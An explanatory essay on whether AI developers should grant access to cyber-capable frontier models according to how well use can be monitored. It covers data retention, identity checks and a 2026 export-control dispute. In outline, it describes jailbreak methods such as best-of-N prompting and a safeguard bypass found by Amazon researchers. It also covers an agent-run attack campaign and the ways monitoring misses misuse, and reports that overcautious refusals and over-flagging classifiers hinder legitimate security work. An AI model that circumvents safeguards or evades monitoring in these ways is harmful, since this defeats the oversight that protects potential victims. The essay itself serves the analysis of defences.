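# Should a deployer's monitoring capacity decide who gets access to frontier models?

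## Who can see how a frontier model is used

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to individuals and organisations. In 2026 some of them began to base access on who the customer is and how much of the customer's activity someone can observe. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that its most permissive security models might come with limits for customers whose use it cannot see. In June 2026 Anthropic set a general rule in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, under which organisations that want its strongest models must by default accept 30 days' storage of their prompts and the model's answers.

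Suppose two customers ask for a model that can find flaws in software. One is a large bank that wants to repair its own programs before criminals break into them. The other is a two-person security firm that does the same work for its clients. The bank already records what its employees do on its systems and has a team that investigates odd behaviour. The security firm's two partners could only review each other's use.

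Both customers have an honest purpose, but the developer can't establish that from the text of a request. The skill is dual-use. O'Shei (2026) says in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Honest testers also have to do more than find the flaw. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, told the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, in *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), that testers can hardly confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. So the developer has to decide on other grounds. Should the bank get the model and the firm go without because someone can watch how the bank uses it?

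The idea that a developer can offer something between full access and none goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which described an arrangement where the developer keeps the model and outsiders use it under restrictions they cannot easily remove. Shevlane explains in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that laboratories at the time could publish a model for anyone to download, which helped researchers but left the laboratory with no way of knowing what people did with it. They could also keep the model secret, but then nobody outside could study its dangers or benefit from it. OpenAI took a middle way with its language model GPT-3. Researchers and companies sent text to a copy that OpenAI kept, and OpenAI prohibited uses such as targeted political advertising and could cut off anyone whose traffic broke the rules. If a model turned out to do serious damage, the developer could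 still narrow or withdraw access. Shevlane noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses to allow, and suggested that a neutral third party or a government might take over the task. OpenAI and Anthropic still make this decision themselves in the access programs they run today.

### The parties and the routes

Up to four parties are involved when a model is used. The developer trains it. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, may run it on its own computers and sell access. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model internally or builds it into a product, and the end user is the person or program that sends the request. In the example, the bank is a deployer and its employees are end users. At the security firm, the same two people are both the deployer and the end users.

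Anyone judging a request wants to know who sent it, what it contains and what it is for. How much of this each party can see depends on how the request reaches the model.

| Route | Who knows the person's identity | Who can see the content | Who knows the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer, from the account | Developer | End user; the developer can infer it or ask |
| Developer's programming interface | Customer; the developer knows the account holder | Developer, for about 30 days by default; customer, if it keeps logs | Customer |
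| Cloud platform | Customer; the platform knows the account holder | Usually the platform, sometimes the developer | Customer; the platform may ask |
| Product built on the model | Deployer; the developer receives a coded identifier at most | Deployer, and whichever company serves the model | End user; the deployer can guess from what the product does |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

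The developer's own app is the simplest case, because one company holds both the account and the conversation. But an account is weak evidence of who the user is unless the developer has checked their identity.

When customers use a programming interface (API), their software sends requests straight to the developer. OpenAI states in its API documentation that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. The strictest version is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not store prompts or responses once it has processed a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic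 uses safety classifiers, which are automated systems that label a request or response as likely harmful or not. For ZDR customers, it keeps these labels but not the conversations.

On a cloud platform, the company that serves a model may not be the company that made it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a different rule for each developer's models in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, and only software examines it. AWS does not pass the stored material to the developer in either case. Amazon's customers can also reach Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data.

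Microsoft's platform has the same split. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft's data-privacy documentation states that OpenAI cannot access prompts and completions, and that authorised Microsoft employees do any human review. For Claude on the same platform, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Anthropic processes the content while Microsoft manages identity and billing. A policy that requires "monitoring by the provider" would therefore be ambiguous on most cloud platforms. It would also not address attacks spread over two platforms, where each company would have only part of the record.

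When a deployer builds a product on a model, the developer sees requests from one organisation, with perhaps thousands of people behind them. The usual remedy is a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that the deployer attaches to every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make users log in and to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which hides the original. The developer can then trace misuse to one user without learning that user's name. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how companies that pass requests between deployers and several developers can forward these codes too.

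The scheme has gaps because OpenAI's guide to its safety checks recommends the identifiers but does not require them. An identifier also does not carry over from one API or session to the next unless the deployer sends it again. If OpenAI blocks an identifier, the deployer has to stop the person behind it from opening a new account. A deployer that sends no identifiers also takes a risk, since OpenAI may have to act against the deployer's whole organisation to stop one user.

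The last route is to use an open-weight model, whose files, the weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Only the records of the person running the copy show what happens on it, and some security workers choose this route for that reason. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability-research company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues look for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves infrastructure they control. An unpublished flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, complained to the same outlet that refusals by commercial models push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models. Both have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, and their statements don't establish how many professionals have switched.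 But they do show that a customer whom a developer turns away may continue the work where nobody else can monitor it.

### What monitoring capacity consists of

Seeing a request is only the beginning. To monitor use, an organisation has to:

- record requests and responses;
- link those that belong together, across sessions and accounts;
- detect signs of misuse;
- review the alerts;
- act on what the review finds;
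- prove to outsiders that it does all this.

Many organisations can do only some of these things. For example, if a company uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's platform and has Microsoft's approval for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft stores nothing for human reviewers. Its software may still scan each prompt and answer as it passes through, and Microsoft can restrict the account if it finds severe or repeated abuse. But Microsoft concedes in its documentation on abuse monitoring that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

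Under zero data retention, a provider mainly loses the ability to link requests to one another. This matters because some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a larger case from the company's September 2026 threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic has a commercial reason to justify its storage rule, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company, because a system that keeps no record of requests cannot count them.

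For GPT-5, OpenAI says it responds in steps when an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level. It first returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model.

Proof is the least developed of the six, and what exists mostly reassures customers who fear that the provider reads too much. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens a customer's conversations, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Microsoft lets approved customers check a setting that confirms storage for abuse monitoring is off. Neither measure would help a regulator, or anyone else, find out whether the monitoring catches misuse.

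One organisation does not have to do all six. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scheme in which the customer can hold the logs, automated systems search them for patterns, and the customer's own staff review the alerts. The scheme entered public beta in November. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

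The bank in the example could join such a scheme now. The two-partner firm could store its prompts cheaply and easily link the activity of two people, but it has no independent reviewer, and a stranger has little reason to accept the partners' word about each other.

### Monitoring, refusal and blocking

Developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and people often confuse them with monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists training a model to decline harmful requests, monitoring, and restricting a model to vetted users as separate measures that support one another. Its definition of monitoring covers both detecting an attempt to reach a dangerous capability and responding to it, which includes blocking a request on the spot. This section treats blocking separately because it needs no stored record.

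*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows what happens when someone with an ordinary account asks for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw. Either a safety system flags the chat and stops it (blocking), or the model declines and offers a harmless alternative, such as a version scanner (refusal). Neither depends on the person's earlier activity, whereas monitoring looks for a pattern in the record and may lead to a warning or a closed account days later. Microsoft likewise distinguishes filters that run while the model is answering from abuse monitoring, which looks for recurring content and behaviour.

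A verified defender who makes the same request receives the exploit. The most permissive version, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, will also run it against a live target. Refusals and blocks still apply at these levels to plainly malicious work such as stealing credentials, but they stop far less. OpenAI pairs the most permissive version with stronger verification, misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses. The model that the bank and the firm are asking for is useful to them because it refuses less, so monitoring has to catch some of the misuse that refusals would have stopped. The question of whether monitoring capacity should decide access therefore arises for them, but hardly at all for someone who wants help with a letter.

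### Two readings of the question

"Can this customer's use be monitored?" can mean either whether the developer, or a cloud platform in its place, can monitor the customer, or whether the customer can monitor its own users. Developers' terms address both. OpenAI's warning about uses it cannot see concerns the developer's ability to monitor the customer. When OpenAI grants zero data retention, it makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies, and so relies on the customer to monitor them. Kale (2026) emphasizes the second meaning in *The waitlist is not the control*, arguing that a vendor's decision to admit a company does not mean that the company is ready to govern its own use.

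Monitoring by the developer and by the customer both matter, because each covers a weakness in the other. OpenAI writes that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A developer can check who the user is, but the customer usually knows more about the targets and the authorisation. A bank, for example, can look up whether an employee had permission to test a particular server, while the developer sees only an address. But a customer's supervision of its staff doesn't protect against misuse directed by its management. Someone outside the organisation has to be able to see a pattern of such misuse and act on it.

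The two readings can also rank the same customers differently. The bank supervises its employees closely, but if it insists on zero data retention, the developer cannot track the bank's use across requests. The firm can hardly supervise itself, but it could let the developer store and review everything it sends, if its clients consent. So the bank gets the model if access depends on the customer's own monitoring, but the firm may have the better claim if access depends on what the developer can see.

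## Choosing between open access, monitored access and denial

Developers sell most of their models to banks, small firms and everyone else on the same terms. They have to choose between customers only when they judge a model dangerous enough to restrict. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a formal label for such models.

### How a developer decides that a model needs restriction

OpenAI makes this judgement under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. GPT‑5.3‑Codex, in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

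OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the decision on three tests, which required the model to solve hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, find and exploit flaws in web applications, and break into simulated networks from start to finish. It was the first model to pass all three, and it completed 80% of the network scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regards such results as necessary but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but applied the label because it could not rule this out.

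Despite the label, anyone who logged in could use the model's security skills while OpenAI monitored their use, and people who often used the riskier skills had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that other providers would soon offer many models with similar skills, some of them open-weight, so OpenAI wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the model.

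A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. By 1 September it had firmer evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra had escaped the protections of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened an HTML file. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. On 3 September it released Astra to the public, though at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced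 security work.

In *Covered Models*, Anthropic applies that label to models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. The 30-day storage rule applies to these models, and Anthropic justifies it by the need to link requests. By November 2026 Anthropic had designated six models, three called Fable and three called Mythos. All commercial customers can use the Fable models, but only approved partners can use the Mythos models, so the label covers two very different levels of access.

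Outsiders can more easily challenge OpenAI's thresholds, because OpenAI publishes both the definitions and the test results. Anthropic's definition names fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity but no test or score. Both companies grade their own products, and a frightening grade can also serve as advertising. Even a correct grade only shows how much damage misuse could do. To choose a policy, a developer also has to ask how much of that damage each policy would prevent.

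### Comparing the harm under each policy

Suppose that *m* of the organisations that want a model are malicious, and that each would do harm worth *H* with unrestricted access. Monitoring deters a share *d* of them from using the model. It catches each of the others with probability *p*, and catching one averts a share *r* of the harm it would have done. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, a share *s* of the harm still occurs, because attackers turn to substitutes. The expected harm is then:

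- under open access, *mH*;
- under monitored access, *mH*(1 − *d*)(1 − *pr*);
- under denial, *mHs*.

These figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Out of 10,000 organisations that want the model, 5 are malicious, and each can do $20 million of harm. Monitoring deters 40% of them (*d* = 0.4), catches half of the rest (*p* = 0.5) and averts 60% of the harm in the cases it catches (*r* = 0.6). Under denial, substitutes still allow 30% of the harm (*s* = 0.3). Open access then leads to $100 million of harm, monitored access to $42 million and denial to $30 million.

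Denial prevents the most harm here, but it also turns away 9,995 honest organisations. Monitored access is better than denial if its net benefit exceeds the extra $12 million of harm it allows, or about $1,200 per honest organisation. The net benefit is what those organisations gain beyond what they could achieve with other tools, minus the cost of monitoring, including the loss of privacy. Monitored access is better than open access if the monitoring costs less than the $58 million of harm it prevents.

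| Case (all figures invented) | Open | Monitored | Denied | Net benefit at which monitored access beats denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $100m | $42m | $30m | $12m |
| Harm done before any alert (*r* = 0) | $100m | $60m | $30m | $30m |
| Harm done before any alert, and *H* a hundred times larger | $10bn | $6bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| Starting figures, but deterred attackers use substitutes | $100m | $54m | $30m | $24m |

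The result depends heavily on *r*. An attacker who asks for a working exploit has it as soon as the model answers, and closing the account a week later does not retrieve it. If all the harm happens before anyone reacts, *r* is zero and the necessary benefit rises from $12 million to $30 million. If each attack is also a hundred times as damaging, it rises to $3 billion, or about $300,000 for each honest organisation. A large bank could conceivably gain that much from a model that finds flaws in its software, but a two-person security firm would not.

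For harms that are fast or irreversible, monitoring helps mainly by deterring people, and the developer needs measures that work before the model answers, such as blocking, identity checks or denial. Deterrence doesn't work on everyone, since a foreign intelligence service that uses false accounts has little to fear from losing one. If *d* and *r* are both zero, monitored access does as much harm as open access.

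The formula also understates the harm under monitored access, because it assumes that deterred attackers do no harm. If they turn to substitutes as they would under denial, they add $12 million to the total, as in the last row of the table. Monitored access then causes less harm than denial only if *s* is greater than 1 − *pr*, which is 0.7 with these figures. To use this comparison, a developer needs good estimates of how often it catches and stops misuse and of how good the substitutes are. The first estimate is hard to obtain because a developer sees only the misuse it has caught. The quality of the substitutes became the subject of a public dispute in June 2026.

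### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive security work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", according to the text of his letter in News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

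The order applied to one class of people, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because nobody could tell who belonged to that class. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough either. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that foreign employees can also reach a model indirectly, through their company's internal tools and automated agents.

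Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the export controls was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official also accused Anthropic of not taking requests for a fix seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

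Anthropic argued for monitored access in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It conceded that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to use monitoring to detect and stop the attacks that still got through. It gave this plan as the reason for its storage rule.

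The two sides also disagree about what the bypass made possible. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic said the technique led Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

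Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security startup Corridor, took Anthropic's side on this point. He organised an open letter to the government, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Stamos told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon had not even claimed to have made Fable 5 build complete chains of working exploits. He argued that many public models, some of them Chinese, could produce what Amazon did obtain.

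Stamos was in effect arguing that *s* was close to 1 for the behaviour in Amazon's report, so withholding Fable 5 would prevent almost nothing. Anthropic's tests support him, although the company wanted its product back. But Stamos conceded that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, and that it could work through a huge program for hours and then write full exploit chains. *s* was lower for that ability. He proposed that the government write down its safety rules and enforce them only against that ability.

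Stamos's argument poses a problem for the defenders who signed the letter, because if other models find the same flaws, defenders could have used those models while Fable 5 was offline. He replied that companies cannot quickly replace a model they depend on, because few have tested their systems with a substitute. He admitted that this hardly applied to Fable 5, which had been on the market for less than a week, but he thought the sudden loss of an established model such as Claude Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures around the world.

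Officials had a better case if they did not know on 12 June how far the bypass went. When the possible harm is very large, a short suspension while experts investigate can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. But such a suspension needs a stated standard for ending it, and Stamos complained that there was none. When aviation authorities ground an aircraft, he said, the manufacturer knows why and what it has to fix. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

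Some early reports wrongly dated Fable 5's return to around 18 June. Tech Jack Solutions withdrew its own report and confirmed that both models were still offline on 22 June. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June by allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100, all US companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

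For these organisations, the government stopped asking about each user's nationality and relied on its approval of the employer. It also let the model with fewer safeguards return first, to customers it knew, while the better-protected Fable 5 stayed offline because anyone could have signed up for it. Lutnick did not publicly explain this sequence, but it suggests that officials put more trust in knowing the customer than in Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks.

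On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of any malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

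Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier flags more of honest customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

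The outcome was monitored access with stricter blocking and a duty to report misuse to the government. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic named an attack the shutdown had prevented. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT‑5.6 during the same weeks to partners the government had approved. The order therefore affected more than one company's customers.

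### How far open-weight models undercut both policies

Attackers can also use open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. Developers often build safeguards into these models, but the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation warned in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM‑5.2 that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent the safeguards, however robust they are. Safeguards did not even stop Kimi K3, another Chinese model, from attempting exploits and offensive operations during official tests, according to TechInformed.

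How good these substitutes are depends on how far they trail the closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, GLM‑5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, on the institute's 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. The gap was somewhat longer in simulated attacks with many steps.

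Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate of the lag, six to seven months as of October, and ranks GLM‑5.3 as the best open-weight model for such work. Epoch AI uses its own index, so the higher figure does not prove that the lag has grown since July. It had earlier found an average lag of only four months in general capability. Some new releases also fall well short of the leaders. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed that model significantly below the newest closed ones.

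These figures mean that *s* changes over time. When a closed model introduces a new skill, attackers have no equal substitute, so denial can prevent real harm. If the lag stays at six or seven months, open-weight models would reach the level Mythos 5 had in June around the turn of the year. That date is uncertain because an average score can hide a weakness in the skill that matters, such as building long exploit chains. Stamos expected open-weight models to be well past Mythos within a year.

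Denial therefore gains months, and its value depends on how defenders use them. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes "a limited window" for strengthening defences. Denying everyone access wastes part of that window, because the people who could repair the flaws lose the model along with the attackers. Giving only defenders access makes better use of the time, provided the developer can identify them.

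Substitutes also weaken monitoring, because people who dislike being watched can switch to them. Honest customers may switch too. Stamos cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who concluded from the shutdown that companies now need an open-weight model as a backup because they can no longer count on American providers.

Monitoring still has some value when substitutes are as good as the restricted model. With the invented starting figures and *s* = 1, denial leaves all $100 million of harm. Monitored access leaves $82 million, because some attackers still use the monitored model and the monitors stop part of what they do. The $82 million figure is optimistic, since an attacker who loses an account could carry on with an open-weight model. But under denial, the developer would not see the attack at all and could not warn the victim.

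The strongest open-weight models are also hard to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and Stamos noted that GLM‑5.2 is too large for normal home computers. Most people would have to rent access to these models from a hosting company, which is cheap, but the company could then observe what they do.

Stamos concluded that regulating the underlying models will not be useful because of open-weight competition. The measured lags support the narrower conclusion that a restriction can prevent harm until an open-weight model has the same skill. A developer should therefore reconsider the restriction each time an open-weight model catches up. After that, turning away the two-person firm protects hardly anyone, because attackers can already get the same skill elsewhere.

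## Checking who the customer is

A developer that wants to give a model to defenders but not attackers has to tell them apart, ideally before their first request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use versions of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a method from banking. Many countries require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, to make it harder for criminals and terrorists to move money. An AI developer that follows the banks checks the applicant's identity document, then the company behind the applicant, sanctions lists, and the purpose of the work. It also has to repeat some of these checks later, because customers change.

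### The person

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical check. The user presents a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. The document must be the physical original, so Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital licences. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but keeps no copies.

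The document shows that a government has issued an identity to someone. The selfie is a liveness test, meant to show that the person in the document is in front of the camera. Together they make it harder to sign up with a stolen scan, but they don't show whether the person is acting for someone else, who will use the account the next day, or what the person intends. A bank employee who plans to sell software flaws to criminals can pass both checks with a genuine passport.

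The main use of an identity check is therefore to attach consequences to misuse. People who have handed over a passport know that investigators can trace them, and if the developer bans them, they cannot return with just a new email address. In the comparison of policies above, this raises *d*, the share of attackers whom monitoring deters. Vetting also leaves an attacker fewer places from which to reach a dangerous capability, according to Shah and colleagues.

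Even a successful check may not establish what a government wants to know about a customer. Anthropic accepts either a passport or a driving licence. A passport would have helped it apply the June order against foreign users, but a driving licence usually does not show nationality.

Anthropic checks the identity of only some users. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, the company introduced limited checks in April 2026 and then revised its privacy policy, effective 8 July. Under the revised policy, Anthropic may collect an image of the identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, templates of facial geometry, and the result of the check. It may ask for these "in certain circumstances", which the policy does not define. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged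 Claude users* describes the people affected as users Anthropic has flagged.

Some users objected to the choice of Persona because Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, had answered the same complaint from Discord users by saying that Thiel has no role in Persona's operations. The more serious worry, that identity documents might leak, belongs with the other privacy risks.

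Anthropic's new policy covers only its consumer plans, according to its summary of the changes. A bank or security firm that uses Claude under a commercial contract goes through identity checks elsewhere, for instance when it applies to the Cyber Verification Program. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic asks applicants for details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and a signed statement that they have certain security controls. An organisation applies once, and its administrators then choose which employees get access. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for the program's "Defense" level.

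OpenAI has checked the identities of applicants to its cyber program, Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), since launching it in February 2026. It started with an automated check and in April added further levels for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and secure their account before starting the identity check. Passing it does not guarantee admission, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security in general.

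### The company and its owners

Organisations go through a second check, which banks call "know your business". According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the organisation fills in a form, Persona emails the contact named there to verify the business, and OpenAI then judges for itself whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and an identity document from the person applying.

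A registration number shows that a company exists, but not whether it does any business, whether the applicant may speak for it, or who controls it. Criminals and governments can use a front company, which is properly registered but hides the people behind it. Banks therefore try to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, whatever names appear on the paperwork.

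A customer's ownership matters to Anthropic because the company refuses to sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Such a subsidiary can have a local address, a local registration number and a local director with a valid passport, so only its ownership would show that Anthropic's rule applies.

Google also looks at an organisation's past before giving it early access to Gemini models for cybersecurity through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and "record of ethical operations". Past conduct is better evidence of intentions than any registration document, but new companies have little history to check. The program opened on 2 September with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists its priorities as governments, operators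 of critical infrastructure such as financial networks, and major technology platforms. The bank from the earlier example would fit this list, but the two-person security firm would have to persuade Google that it belonged among the program's cybersecurity partners.

### Sanctions lists

The next step is to compare the names of the person, the company and any known owners with official lists. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that providers of biological AI tools check three American lists: the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List. They would also exclude anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons. They prefer such lists to judgements of character because the criteria are objective.

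OpenAI had introduced sanctions screening through Persona by 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. In 2026 it tightened its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

A clean sanctions screening shows only that the customer's name is not on a list. Governments list people they already know about, so a first-time offender passes, as does a sanctioned group that applies through a front company. Screening therefore depends on first checking who owns the company that is applying.

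### The stated purpose

Developers also ask what the customer wants to do. Under the English terms on OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian version of its application page, the customer guarantees that everything in the application is true and must tell OpenAI if anything important changes. A false answer is a material breach of contract. If someone uses the customer's credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer has to cover it, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

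These terms frighten customers who have something to lose. A bank would take them to its lawyers, but a criminal using a front company with no assets can sign without worrying. The terms are also a serious burden for an honest two-partner firm, since one stolen login could lead to a claim larger than the firm is worth.

The stated purpose can also exclude honest applicants by accident. OpenAI lets approved customers test systems they do not own if the owner has authorised it. But its onboarding guide limits the program to a customer's internal security work, which it says does not include "externally offered security services". The two partners work for clients, so they might not qualify through the ordinary route even if all their answers were true. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI has a separate program for partners,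 who may use the models in security work for their own clients.

A developer can rarely confirm a stated purpose when the customer applies. The statement is more useful later, provided someone is monitoring the customer's behaviour and can compare the two. Feldman and colleagues give an example from biology. A researcher who has declared work on influenza vaccines can be expected to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer can let this pass. If the same sequences come from someone who said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes, the reviewer has a reason to ask questions.

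### Keeping the account with the person who passed

All these checks assess the customer at the time of application, so anyone who later steals the account gets the customer's access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI addresses this by requiring individual members of its cyber program to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret credential stored on a small physical device. The credential never leaves the device, so a thief who has tricked a member into revealing a password still cannot log in.

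OpenAI announced the rule for 1 September 2026, though its help pages now give existing members until 1 October. Members who do not comply go back to ordinary ChatGPT access. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. The device must have a current certificate under the FIDO2 industry standard, and OpenAI must be able to verify the device's model when the member registers it. OpenAI warns that a member who loses every device and every recovery key may never get the account back.

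The rule gives good protection against stolen passwords, but it doesn't stop a member from lending the device to a friend or sending requests on a friend's behalf. It also covers only individuals. Organisations often use the API, where software identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that can be copied. For its most restricted cyber model, OpenAI therefore accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer. Google requires Fairwind partners to give each user a separate login that resists phishing, and to track which employees have access and how they use it.

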